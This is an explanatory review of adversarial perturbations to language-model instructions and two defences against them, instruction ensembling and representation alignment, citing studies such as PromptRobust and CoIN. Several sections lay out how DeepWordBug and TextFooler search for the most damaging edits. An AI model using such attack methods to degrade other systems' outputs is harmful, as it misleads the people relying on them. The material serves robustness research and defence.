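# Instruction ensembling and representation alignment as defences against perturbed prompts

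## What is a perturbed instruction, and how is the damage measured?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. People who use one repeatedly for the same job, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, usually write one fixed description of the job, called the instruction, and combine it with each review, called an item. A perturbation is a change to the wording, spelling or format of the instruction that ought to leave the task the same. Models often do worse after such a change, sometimes much worse, and researchers have proposed several defences. Instruction ensembling runs the model with several versions of the instruction and takes the majority answer. Representation alignment trains the model so that clean and perturbed instructions produce similar internal states. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness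 to Perturbed Instructions*, compared both with other defences and suggested that these two suit large changes of meaning better than subtle edits. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as subtle, who or what picks the edits, and how one measures the damage.

### One item or every item

Most early work on fooling text models altered individual items. Misspelling a few words in a spam email may get it past a filter, but the filter still handles every other email as before. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that an altered instruction can affect every item, because the model processes the instruction together with each one. The paper writes the input as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the item. Attacking an item means finding the change to x that most increases the model's error on that x, while attacking the instruction means finding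 one change to P that most increases the total error over the whole dataset.

In the worst case, the model stops doing the task and fails on every item. More often it gets some items right and others wrong, so the damage has to be measured as a rate. Using one instruction for all the items also helps the defender, because one repair covers every item.

### Changing letters and changing words

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of edit with an instruction for sentiment classification. The two permitted answers, "positive" and "negative", follow the instruction unchanged in each version.

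| Version | Wording before the two labels |
|---|---|
| Clean | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as |
| Character-level edits | Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as |
| Word-level edits | Estimating the emotion of the given text and classify it as |

A character-level edit inserts, deletes or swaps letters, while a word-level edit replaces a whole word with a supposed near-synonym. Most people would correct the character-level version without effort. The word-level version is odder because the grammar no longer works and "emotion" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "sentiment".

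The misspellings come from DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) designed for attacks on items and described in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It requires only the ability to send text to the model and see the resulting scores. First it ranks the words by their effect on the prediction, using one of four scoring rules. One rule replaces a word with a marker for "unknown" and records how far the model's score moves. The others compare scores with and without the word, using only the text before it, only the text after it, or a combination of both comparisons. Then it misspells the top-ranked words. "Computer" can become "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer". A limit on edit distance, the number of single-letter changes between the two texts, keeps the result readable.

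The ranking matters far more than the kind of typo. With up to 30 letter changes per text, the best scoring rule cut the accuracy of a word-based network by 68% on average over eight datasets, while misspelling randomly chosen words cut it by about 7%. The networks of 2018 were also easy to attack, because many looked words up in a fixed dictionary and treated anything misspelt as "unknown". Current language models split text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A misspelt word therefore reaches the model as an unusual sequence of fragments that keeps some of the information.

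TextFooler (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019, *Is BERT Really Robust?*) makes the word-level edits. It ranks words by how much the model's prediction depends on them, which it tests by deleting each in turn, and skips stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when"). Starting with the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in a word embedding, a table that gives every word a list of numbers, here tuned so that synonyms lie close together. It keeps candidates that have the same part of speech and leave the whole sentence similar enough to the original. If any candidate changes the model's answer, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise, it picks the one that most lowers the model's confidence and goes on to the next word. On short film reviews, this reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model at the time, from 86%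 to 11.5%, with about one word in six changed.

*TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for such attacks, breaks any attack into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a set of possible changes and a search method. Agrawal and colleagues adapted this framework to attack instructions. Their goal is the largest possible loss of performance, and the possible changes are DeepWordBug's letter edits or TextFooler's word replacements. The two constraints they name are that stop words and class labels stay unchanged. Keeping the labels unchanged makes the test fair, because a model given "postive" as one of its two options might well return that spelling, and a scoring script would mark it wrong.

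The search is greedy. Starting from the clean instruction, it generates every variant that one further edit can produce, discards any that change a protected word, and scores the rest by the damage they do. It keeps the most damaging variant and repeats the process until it has used up a fixed number of queries or has no permitted edits left. TextAttack normally stops once the damage passes a threshold, but Agrawal and colleagues removed that stop so the search would continue looking for more damaging variants. Because the search never backtracks, it can miss a more harmful combination of edits. The variant it finds is still much closer to a worst case than to an ordinary typing mistake, and results from this kind of test should be read accordingly.

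### Performance drop rate

Zhu and colleagues introduced the usual measure of damage, the performance drop rate or PDR. For classification tasks it is the share of clean-instruction accuracy that the model loses under the perturbed instruction:

PDR = 1 − (accuracy with the perturbed instruction ÷ accuracy with the clean instruction)

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly with the clean instruction and 66 with the perturbed one. Then PDR = 1 − 66/80 = 0.175. A PDR of 0 means no loss, and a negative PDR means the perturbed instruction worked better, which does happen. The example is realistic. Across the two undefended models that Agrawal and colleagues tested, accuracy with clean instructions averaged 80.1%, and the PDR was 0.174 for word-level edits and 0.077 for character-level ones.

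PDR is a ratio, so it allows comparison between easy and hard tasks, but it exaggerates the damage to models that could hardly do the task to begin with. A fall from 20% to 6% is the same 14 points as in the example, but gives a PDR of 0.70. In PromptRobust, for example, the most fragile model, Vicuna-13B, had an average PDR of 0.83 on film-review sentiment. The task has two possible answers, and the model's accuracy with clean instructions averaged 21% over the full pool of prompts. The attacks started from its better prompts, but its baseline was still clearly unreliable.

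The PDR can also mislead when it describes a defence, because Agrawal and colleagues compute both accuracies with the defence switched on. A defence that ruined performance on clean instructions could still score a perfect 0, so the PDR means little without the clean accuracy. In their experiments, clean accuracy under every defence stayed within about one point of the undefended 80.1%, so this problem does not arise.

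### Similar does not mean harmless

Researchers usually measure how subtle an edit is by embedding similarity. A text-embedding model converts a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the original and edited sentences. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, so the subtler the edit, the higher the score. Agrawal and colleagues used an embedding model called E5 Mistral, which produces 4,096 numbers per sentence. DeepWordBug's edits were subtler than TextFooler's by this measure, and Agrawal and colleagues based their suggestion about the two defences on that observation.

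Instructions less similar to the original also tended to do more damage. The correlation between similarity and PDR was −0.695 for character-level edits and −0.547 for word-level edits. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a straight-line fit, similarity accounts for a little under half of the variation in PDR for character-level edits and about 30% for word-level edits. Similarity is therefore informative, but an edit with a high similarity score can still be damaging.

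A high similarity score does not guarantee the same meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of a passage. The average was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4 ("agree"). One edit turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one. When they raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports a similar problem in a test of whether two questions are duplicates. People gave the original label to only 71.5% of TextFooler's versions, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" engineer.

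Those studies concern items. For instructions, Zhu and colleagues tuned the attacks to find better synonyms and had five volunteers compare 100 altered prompts with the originals. The volunteers accepted at least 85%. But in one of the paper's own examples, TextFooler changed an instruction to calculate "the answer" to a mathematics problem into one to calculate "the address". Some of the damage from word-level edits is probably due to changes in the instruction's meaning, not fragility in the model.

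Conversely, a perturbation can do large damage without changing the meaning. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 symbols. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap in scores between the best and worst separators was 18 to 29 points for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A Llama model almost nine times larger was no less sensitive to the choice of separator. GPT-4o's score ranged from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?", although its average of 69.3% implies that most separators did much less harm.

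### What the model computes

An embedding score comes from a separate model, so two instructions with similar E5 Mistral embeddings may still be represented differently inside the model that carries them out. That model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which updates them using the surrounding tokens. The vectors at a given layer are the input's hidden representation at that layer, and representation alignment works on them directly. Llama 3 8B, one of the two models in the 2025 comparison, has 32 layers.

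Retraining every weight in a model takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze the original weights and, for each weight matrix they select, train two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it. Switching the adapters off restores the original model.

### From PromptRobust to 2026

PromptRobust was the first large test of altered instructions, with 4,788 adversarial prompts over 13 datasets. Its companion library, PromptBench, later supplied the instructions for the 2025 comparison. The averages for the two methods described above varied enormously from model to model:

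| Model | PDR, DeepWordBug | PDR, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Word-level edits did more harm than character-level ones in every row, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the standard deviations are often as large as the averages. The paper's introduction also puts the average loss from word-level attacks at 39%, while its results give 33% for the stronger of the two word-level methods and 31% for TextFooler. Model size did not predict robustness. Flan-T5-large, the smallest model, was more robust than models over ten times larger. GPT-4 had a low average PDR of 0.08, but Zhu and colleagues could not afford to run the search against it and reused prompts found for ChatGPT. Such prompts generally transferred poorly between models, so the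 figure probably makes GPT-4 look more robust than it is.

Reviews still rely on large figures from that period. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, and one of 45 points between the best and worst prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat. Newer measurements are mostly smaller. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered French inputs to six open models and found that heavy perturbation reduced accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 points. Keyboard typos, the most harmful type, reduced it by 0.89 to 4.02 points. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probability estimates were not correspondingly more robust. The edits were not chosen by a search for harmful ones, which explains part of the contrast with PromptRobust.

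Rewording a prompt can still change results substantially in small open models. *MemToC* (2026), a test of what models do when a tool contradicts what they remember, found that three phrasings of the same question moved one of its main measures by 7 to 15 points within a single model, enough to reverse rankings. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models as content moderators, a paraphrase of the policy instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 97% to 49%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's only from 21% to 24%. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance went with lower variance, which suggests that stronger models would behave more consistently.

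The best models of late 2026 are steadier than earlier ones but still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Altered wording explains only some of that gap, because the variants can also change the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*), and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The exam measures consistency in general, so its 85.8% is not a PDR.

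## How does a vote over several versions of an instruction work?

Instruction ensembling helps when different wordings of an instruction lead a model to make mistakes on different items. If the model misjudges a film review under only one of five wordings, the majority answer is still right, but if it misjudges the review under all five, the majority answer is wrong. The method's value therefore depends mostly on where the wordings come from and how often they lead to mistakes on the same items.

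### From several wordings to one answer

A person or a model produces n versions of the instruction. The model doing the task then processes every item once under each version, and a few lines of code return the most common answer for each item. An odd n prevents ties when there are two permitted answers, but ties can still occur when there are three or more, so the code needs a rule for breaking them.

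Instead of counting answers, the code can average the probabilities that the model assigns to each permitted label over the n versions and return the label with the highest average. This uses more information, because a version that gives the labels nearly equal probabilities counts for less than one that strongly favours a label. But one bad version can then do more harm. If four versions give "positive" a probability of 0.6 and the fifth gives it 0.01, the vote is four to one for "positive", but the average is 0.48, so the answer is "negative". Averaging also requires access to the model's probabilities, which providers of closed models do not always give.

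Either way, the amount of computation grows in proportion to n. The film-review test set that Agrawal and colleagues used has about 1,800 reviews, so five versions require about 9,000 runs. Producing the versions takes very little computation by comparison, because it happens once per instruction rather than once per review. Self-denoising, a rival defence in which a language model tries to restore the perturbed instruction before the task begins, also happens once per instruction. It adds between one and five calls in total, and each review is then processed only once, so a vote has to perform noticeably better than self-denoising to justify the extra computation.

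### Independent versions and derived versions

Five people who know the task could each write an instruction from scratch. If an edit then damages one of the five, the result of the vote in a task with two labels can change only on items where the other four split evenly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general guarantee that a committee of models cannot change its answer if a strict majority of its members, such as three of five, give the same answer under every permitted edit.

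A defence against perturbed instructions usually has only the damaged text to work with, because anyone with a clean copy would use that instead. Every version must therefore be derived from text that lacks the information the edit removed. For example, TextFooler changed "the answer" to "the address" in a mathematics instruction. A model asked for five paraphrases of the changed instruction could return five fluent instructions to calculate an address. A vote over them would be unanimous but useless, so the rewriting step has to repair the instruction as well as vary it.

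Agrawal and colleagues generate the versions of the instruction with the same prompt they use for self-denoising. The prompt says that an adversarial attack may have altered the sentence and instructs the model to restore the original without changing the class labels. It includes three worked examples, one of which corrects "made coupling of condemns" to "given pair of sentences". Self-denoising generates one repair at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks the most likely token. Ensembling samples five repairs at temperature 1, which adds randomness to the choice of each token, then runs every item under all five and takes the majority label. The damaged instruction is not included in the vote unless one of the samples happens to reproduce it.

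The 2025 version of ensembling is a vote over five attempts at self-denoising. The vote can improve on a typical attempt only if the attempts make different errors.

### The arithmetic of five votes

Suppose that each of five versions gives the right answer on an item with probability p, independently of the others, and that there are two possible answers. The vote is right if three, four or five versions are right:

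P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Each version is right | The vote of five is right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 94.2% |

A majority vote over several versions of an instruction raises accuracy when each version is right more than half the time, and lowers it when each is right less than half the time. This is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it, the chance of a correct majority rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty, provided that the voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

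One model's answers to five versions of an instruction are unlikely to be independent. If they were, and each was right 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right 83.7% of the time. Suppose instead that the answers are all right or all wrong together 80% of the time and independent the other 20%. The vote is then right 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 83.7% = 72.7% of the time, a gain of less than three percentage points for five times the computation.

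A formula from survey statistics turns the correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. In the example ρ is 0.8, so the five versions are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Errors are highly correlated even between different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same prompt and 1,000 pairs of sentences, and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, the best single model scored 71.8%, and a simulation of independent voters with the same individual error rates scored about 94%. On a second dataset, the best model scored 84.2% and the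 majority vote 77.7%. Some of the shared "errors" are debatable, because the reference answer was the majority opinion of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Still, all nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A single model's errors across five wordings are probably more correlated than this, since any gap in its knowledge remains whatever the wording.

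### Errors that a vote cannot correct

A sarcastic review may mislead a model however the instruction is phrased, in which case all the versions share the error. Different models often shared errors too in a multiple-choice test of Colombian law. When several of the 15 models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

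Voting can lower accuracy even when each version averages above 50%, because its effect depends on how accurate the versions are on each item. Suppose all five versions are always right on half the items, and each is right 40% of the time on the other half. A single version averages 70%, as before. The vote is right on all of the first half but only 31.7% of the second, so it averages 65.9%.

In the 2025 comparison, Agrawal and colleagues measured an accuracy on clean instructions of 80.0% with the vote and 80.1% without it. If five versions with that accuracy had made independent errors, the vote would have reached about 94%. Rewriting a clean instruction changes little, so the five versions were probably near copies, and the remaining errors came from the items or from the limits of the models. When the instruction was perturbed, ensembling reduced the average loss by about a third. That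 gain must have come almost entirely from undoing damage to the instruction, not from better judgement about difficult items.

### Votes over formats

Format changes are among the subtlest perturbations, since they alter capitals, spacing and punctuation but keep every word of the task. If voting worked only against large changes of meaning, it should have little effect on them.

The method's early results were very good. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models, mostly from 2021 to 2023, on four classification datasets. Their prompts contained worked examples, and each template specified how to introduce an input and its label, and what to put between them. These options gave 216 templates for film reviews and 168 for each of the other three datasets. Picking one good template was unreliable because the best templates for one model were often not the best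 for another, even within the same family.

Voronov and colleagues instead averaged label probabilities over several templates. For most models accuracy peaked at four or five templates, so they settled on five. These are their results on film reviews with two worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | One template | Five templates |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 65% (±17) | 74% (±7) |
| Falcon 40B | 79% (±17) | 93% (±1) |
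| Llama 2 13B | 79% (±17) | 85% (±9) |
| Llama 2 70B | 83% (±14) | 95% (±1) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations in percentage points. For Llama 2 70B, the gain is close to what five independent voters would achieve, which suggests that most of its errors came from the templates rather than the reviews. However, the baseline is an average template, so a lucky choice of a single template could do as well. Voronov and colleagues had also tried a majority vote, but it did poorly on tasks with many classes. They warned that a small ensemble could lose accuracy if it included a bad template.

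In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, which were either multiple-choice or classification with two to four possible answers. They varied six features of the prompt format, such as capitalisation, separators and the numbering of options. For each task, they measured the spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy over ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

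Averaging over five formats significantly reduced the spread on four of the eight models, but it also lowered accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues examined the individual formats and found that one sometimes did badly and lowered the average, as in the example with the probability of 0.01. Batch Calibration reduced the spread on six models and raised accuracy on all eight, with almost no extra computation. It estimates a model's bias towards each label over a batch of items and subtracts that bias. Training low-rank adapters on varied formats raised accuracy the most but reduced the spread on only one model.

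Seleznyov and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks, this time with a majority vote, because that doesn't require access to probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy, single format | Accuracy, vote | Spread, single format | Spread, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 62.5% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

The vote reduced the spread in results across formats in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them, but accuracy hardly changed. One would expect this if most of the remaining errors came from the task items themselves.

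Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the better result to the vote's resistance to outliers. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate that effect because the models changed along with the method. The larger models were much steadier from the start and may have had no disastrous formats to average in. Their result also does not contradict the poor performance of majority votes in 2024. When there are many labels, votes can scatter so widely that a handful decides the outcome, which is less likely with only two to four labels.

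The large failures in this comparison occurred when the test data differed from what a method assumed, and they mostly affected methods other than format ensembling. Seleznyov and colleagues thinned out each task until one class made up 90% of the items. Every method performed worse, but Batch Calibration fell the most relative to the others because its correction pushes predictions towards an even split between the labels. Its average rank among the five approaches fell from 2.6 to 3.2, where 1 is best. The average rank of format ensembling improved slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3, but was still not good. When Seleznyov and colleagues trained the adapters on a separate, general-purpose dataset, accuracy fell below that of the untrained baseline. Format ensembles avoid this risk because they involve no training.

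These tests are evidence against the idea that ensembling is unsuitable for subtle perturbations, but they do not settle whether it suits misspelt instructions. The formats were all intact and came from the same pool, nobody searched for the most harmful ones, and no version had to be recovered from a damaged original.

### Votes over rewordings

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested votes over full rewordings of an instruction. The task was to sort 500 questions into six types by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number or a location. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, half of them formal and half conversational. Across the individual prompts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%.

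For GPT-4o mini, two single prompts gave the same label 71% of the time on average. Two votes of five prompts each agreed nearly 90% of the time, and two votes of ten agreed 95% of the time. Accuracy was also about 9% higher with ten prompts than with one. Some of the agreement may be an artefact, because two sets of ten from a pool of 20 can share several prompts. Liu also cautions that a vote can entrench a shared mistake, making the results more repeatable but not more correct.

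Whether varied prompts are better than repeated runs of one good prompt seems to depend on how the prompts differ. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared 12 different prompts for checking proofs with 12 runs of the best single prompt. The varied prompts gave higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on valid and invalid proofs) and more consistent verdicts. Each prompt directed the model to a different aspect of the proof, so the model could find a flaw with one prompt that it missed with another.

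Varying the prompts did not help with solving problems. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gave GPT-OSS-120B eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and took a weighted vote. With the same prompt each time, it solved 39.3 on average over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures of four strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, scored 40, 40 and 38, which are differences within the noise. Used alone, the alternative strategies scored 36 to 39, so mixing them in replaced some good votes with slightly weaker ones. At a temperature of 1, repeated runs of one prompt already differed a good deal. Both experiments varied the method of solution or checking, which changes more than a paraphrase does, so a vote over rewordings has even less diversity.

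### Paraphrases for a robot

The clearest failure of paraphrase voting comes from robotics. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied policies, here meaning models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. One of them, OpenVLA, has 7 billion parameters and had learned each of its ten simulated tasks from one fixed instruction.

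Movements are continuous, so the most common answer is not defined. Li and colleagues instead used the medoid, which is the proposed action with the smallest total distance to the other proposals. Averaging the proposals could be dangerous. If one is to grasp a bowl from the left and another from the right, the average may drive the gripper into the bowl.

They ran 250 episodes under each of these conditions:

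| Instructions given to the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The training instruction | 85.6% |
| The training instruction, medoid of four random samples | 86.4% |
| The training instruction and three paraphrases, medoid of four | 68.8% |
| One paraphrase, medoid of four random samples | 58.0% |
| Three paraphrases, medoid of three | 53.2% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |

Adding three paraphrases to the training instruction lowered performance by 16.8 points. The paraphrases were worse instructions for this policy, and on 72% of its decisions the robot carried out an action that a paraphrase had produced. The selection step did not cause the drop, because the same step applied to four samples of the training instruction did no harm. A deployed system would have only the user's wording, so the relevant comparison for it is between three paraphrases and one. Using three instead of one improved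 performance by 5.6 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Li and colleagues explain the result by splitting each version's error into two parts. Version k has a systematic bias bₖ, which is the error that its wording causes every time, and a random error that averages out to zero. If K versions are averaged, the expected squared error is

‖average of the bₖ‖² + (average variance of the random errors) ÷ K

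Adding more versions shrinks the second term, but it shrinks the first only if the biases point in different directions and cancel. Strictly, the formula describes the mean, not the medoid, but the medoid is chosen from the same proposals. The results fit the formula. Taking four samples of one paraphrase raised success from 47.6% to 58.0%, so some of the error was random, but the policy's success rate remained 27.6 points below its level with the training instruction.

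The same reasoning applies to five repairs of one damaged instruction. A vote can reduce error from randomness in the rewriting (the second term), but extra samples do not restore meaning that the edit destroyed (the first term).

OpenVLA is an extreme case. A general language model has seen the same request phrased in many ways, so a paraphrase rarely does so much worse than the original. The damage also varied among robot policies. OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger related model, lost 10.4 points when the instruction was paraphrased on a set of tasks where only the instruction identified the goal. A vote over paraphrases recovered 3.6 of those points, a gain of borderline statistical significance. On the tasks in the table, voting made almost no difference to OpenVLA-OFT's score.

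Voting was also slow. OpenVLA-OFT took 2.98 times as long with four instructions as with one, even when the hardware processed them together, and the policy had to repeat this at every decision. Li and colleagues got better results from about an hour of extra training on OpenVLA's original demonstrations paired with 210 paraphrased instructions. The success rate under a paraphrase rose to 83.6%, compared with 50.8% for a copy that had the same amount of extra training on the original instructions alone. The rate was also 83.6% with phrasings left out of the training. Adding the vote to the retrained policy made no measurable difference.

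## How is a model trained to represent clean and perturbed instructions alike?

Extra training helped OpenVLA, but that training only paired new wordings with the right movements. Representation alignment also compares the model's hidden representations of clean and perturbed wordings.

If two inputs gave identical vectors at every token position of one layer, the layers above would process them identically and predict the same next token. In practice the vectors never match exactly, and a misspelt instruction usually has more tokens than the clean one, so the positions do not line up. Training methods therefore match something simpler, such as one token's vector or an average over tokens. This makes the same answer more likely but does not guarantee it. A model can also reach the same answer from quite different internal states, so it can be robust to perturbations even when its representations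 are not aligned.

Models do not represent equivalent prompts alike by default. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites work by Aissi and colleagues in which hidden states grouped prompts by shared words rather than shared meaning. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) examined whether distances between the representations of equivalent prompts matter. They asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, a set of varied language and reasoning tasks. Five models were on average between 2.2 and 5.6 points less accurate with the new instructions than with wordings from their own training.

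Sun and colleagues then measured how far each new instruction's representation in the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 was from the nearest familiar one. On MMLU, the average distance was 19.8 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. On three groups of BIG-bench tasks, the distances were 25 to 38 and accuracy fell by 2.0 to 3.4 points. Across individual instructions, the relationship between distance and lost accuracy was weak (p = 0.08), so distance is at best a rough predictor of how much accuracy will fall.

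### Soft prompts and matching answers

Sun and colleagues start by adding a soft prompt, a few extra vectors placed in front of the instruction as if they were tokens. Training can set these vectors to any values, so they need not correspond to real words. Training updates only the soft prompt and the small network that generates it, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

The training loss has two parts:

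loss = cross-entropy + 0.8 × KL divergence

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 when they are equal. Here it compares the model's answer probabilities under a reference instruction with those under a paraphrase, token by token. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 under the reference instruction and 0.6 under the paraphrase, the divergence of the second distribution from the first is about 0.23.

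Strictly speaking, this method is output consistency training, because its loss does not use hidden representations. Sun and colleagues describe it as aligning representations because they expect similar predictions to go with similar internal states. Agrawal and colleagues later cited it as a model for their own alignment method, which does compare hidden states.

For training data, GPT-4 paraphrased the instructions of about 1,000 examples for each model. Each batch combined an example under its original instruction with the same example under paraphrases. Sun and colleagues also tried the parts of the method separately, with these accuracies on the students' instructions:

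| What they trained | Flan-T5 3B, MMLU | Flan-T5 3B, BIG-bench | Alpaca 7B, MMLU | Alpaca 7B, BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5% | 51.9% | 39.7% | 42.9% |
| All weights | 40.1% | 42.3% | 39.1% | 42.1% |
| All weights, with KL | 43.6% | 43.1% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Soft prompt | 47.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| Soft prompt, with KL | 47.9% | 53.7% | 41.8% | 46.6% |

Retraining all the weights on so little data made Flan-T5 much worse. Freezing the weights avoided this, but a soft prompt trained only on the paraphrased examples had almost no effect. Adding the KL term improved the results in every column, whichever parameters were trained, which is fairly good evidence that matching the answers helps in its own right. For Alpaca on BIG-bench, the full method narrowed the gap between familiar and new wordings from 4.7 points to 1.3.

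The evidence that this works by bringing representations together is weaker. In the smaller Flan-T5, the average distance between new and familiar instructions fell from 30.1 to 27.9 on yes-or-no tasks, where accuracy rose most, by 4.2 points. The distance also fell slightly on MMLU and on tasks with several classes. On BIG-bench question answering, accuracy improved by 0.4 points even though the distance rose from 22.4 to 23.0. Four groups of tasks are too few to show whether smaller distances caused the gains.

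### Pulling some pairs together and pushing others apart

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, include hidden states in the loss. Their method, CoIN, works on whole examples, each made up of an instruction, an item and an answer. Every example has a positive partner, with the same item and answer but a differently worded instruction, and negatives, with the same instruction but a different item and a different answer.

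Yan and colleagues found that using another task's examples as negatives barely improved robustness. The model already represented different tasks very differently, so the loss soon stopped falling. Two sentences under the same grammar instruction, one acceptable and one not, are much harder to separate.

The contrastive loss for one example is

L_contrast = −log [ e^(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) ÷ ( e^(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

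where h is the example's hidden state at its last token, h⁺ is the partner's, each h⁻ belongs to a negative in the same batch, and τ is 0.05. The loss approaches 0 when h is much closer to its partner than to any negative. The small τ magnifies differences. If the partner has a cosine of 0.9 and a single negative has 0.8, the fraction in brackets is already 0.88.

CoIN adds this to the usual cross-entropy:

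loss = L_answer + w × L_contrast, with w = min(1000, L_answer ÷ L_contrast)

The weight w keeps the two parts of the loss equally large until the contrastive part becomes so small that w reaches its cap of 1,000. (The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the paper describes the number as an upper bound and its experiments fit that description.) Each training update treats w as a constant, so the model cannot lower the loss by manipulating it. Much higher caps reduced accuracy, and low caps made CoIN behave like ordinary fine-tuning.

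Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples from 25 datasets. The only altered instructions they used in training were alternative templates for the same task, because they did not want to assume what kind of noise users would produce. They then tested the model on ten datasets with new instructions, including some that DeepWordBug and TextFooler had altered. They compared it with a model trained on the same data using only the cross-entropy loss.

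| Instructions | Ordinary fine-tuning | CoIN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2% | 71.1% | 1.9 points |
| Character-level edits | 65.6% | 69.4% | 3.8 points |
| Word-level edits | 63.1% | 67.5% | 4.4 points |
| Random letters and digits added at the end | 65.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 points |
| Paraphrases | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.5 points |

From these averages, the PDR for character-level edits is 0.052 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.024 with CoIN, a reduction of just over half. For word-level edits, it falls from 0.088 to 0.051, or by about 43%. CoIN therefore removed a larger share of the damage from misspellings than from swapped words, even though its training included no misspellings, which counts against the suggestion that alignment is unsuitable for subtle edits.

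A plot of hidden states for one grammar dataset shows a similar pattern. Under ordinary fine-tuning, instructions with character-level and word-level perturbations formed almost separate clusters. With CoIN, these clusters largely overlapped, while paraphrases stayed further away.

Some of CoIN's gain probably comes from better classification rather than robustness. The negatives teach the model to separate items with different answers, and accuracy rose on clean instructions too. The largest gains were on grammar (6.3 points) and paraphrase identification (5.4 points), while sentiment, where accuracy was already 89%, gained only 1.4 points. Alpaca is also an early and fairly fragile model, and its training included the tested tasks, though not the tested wordings.

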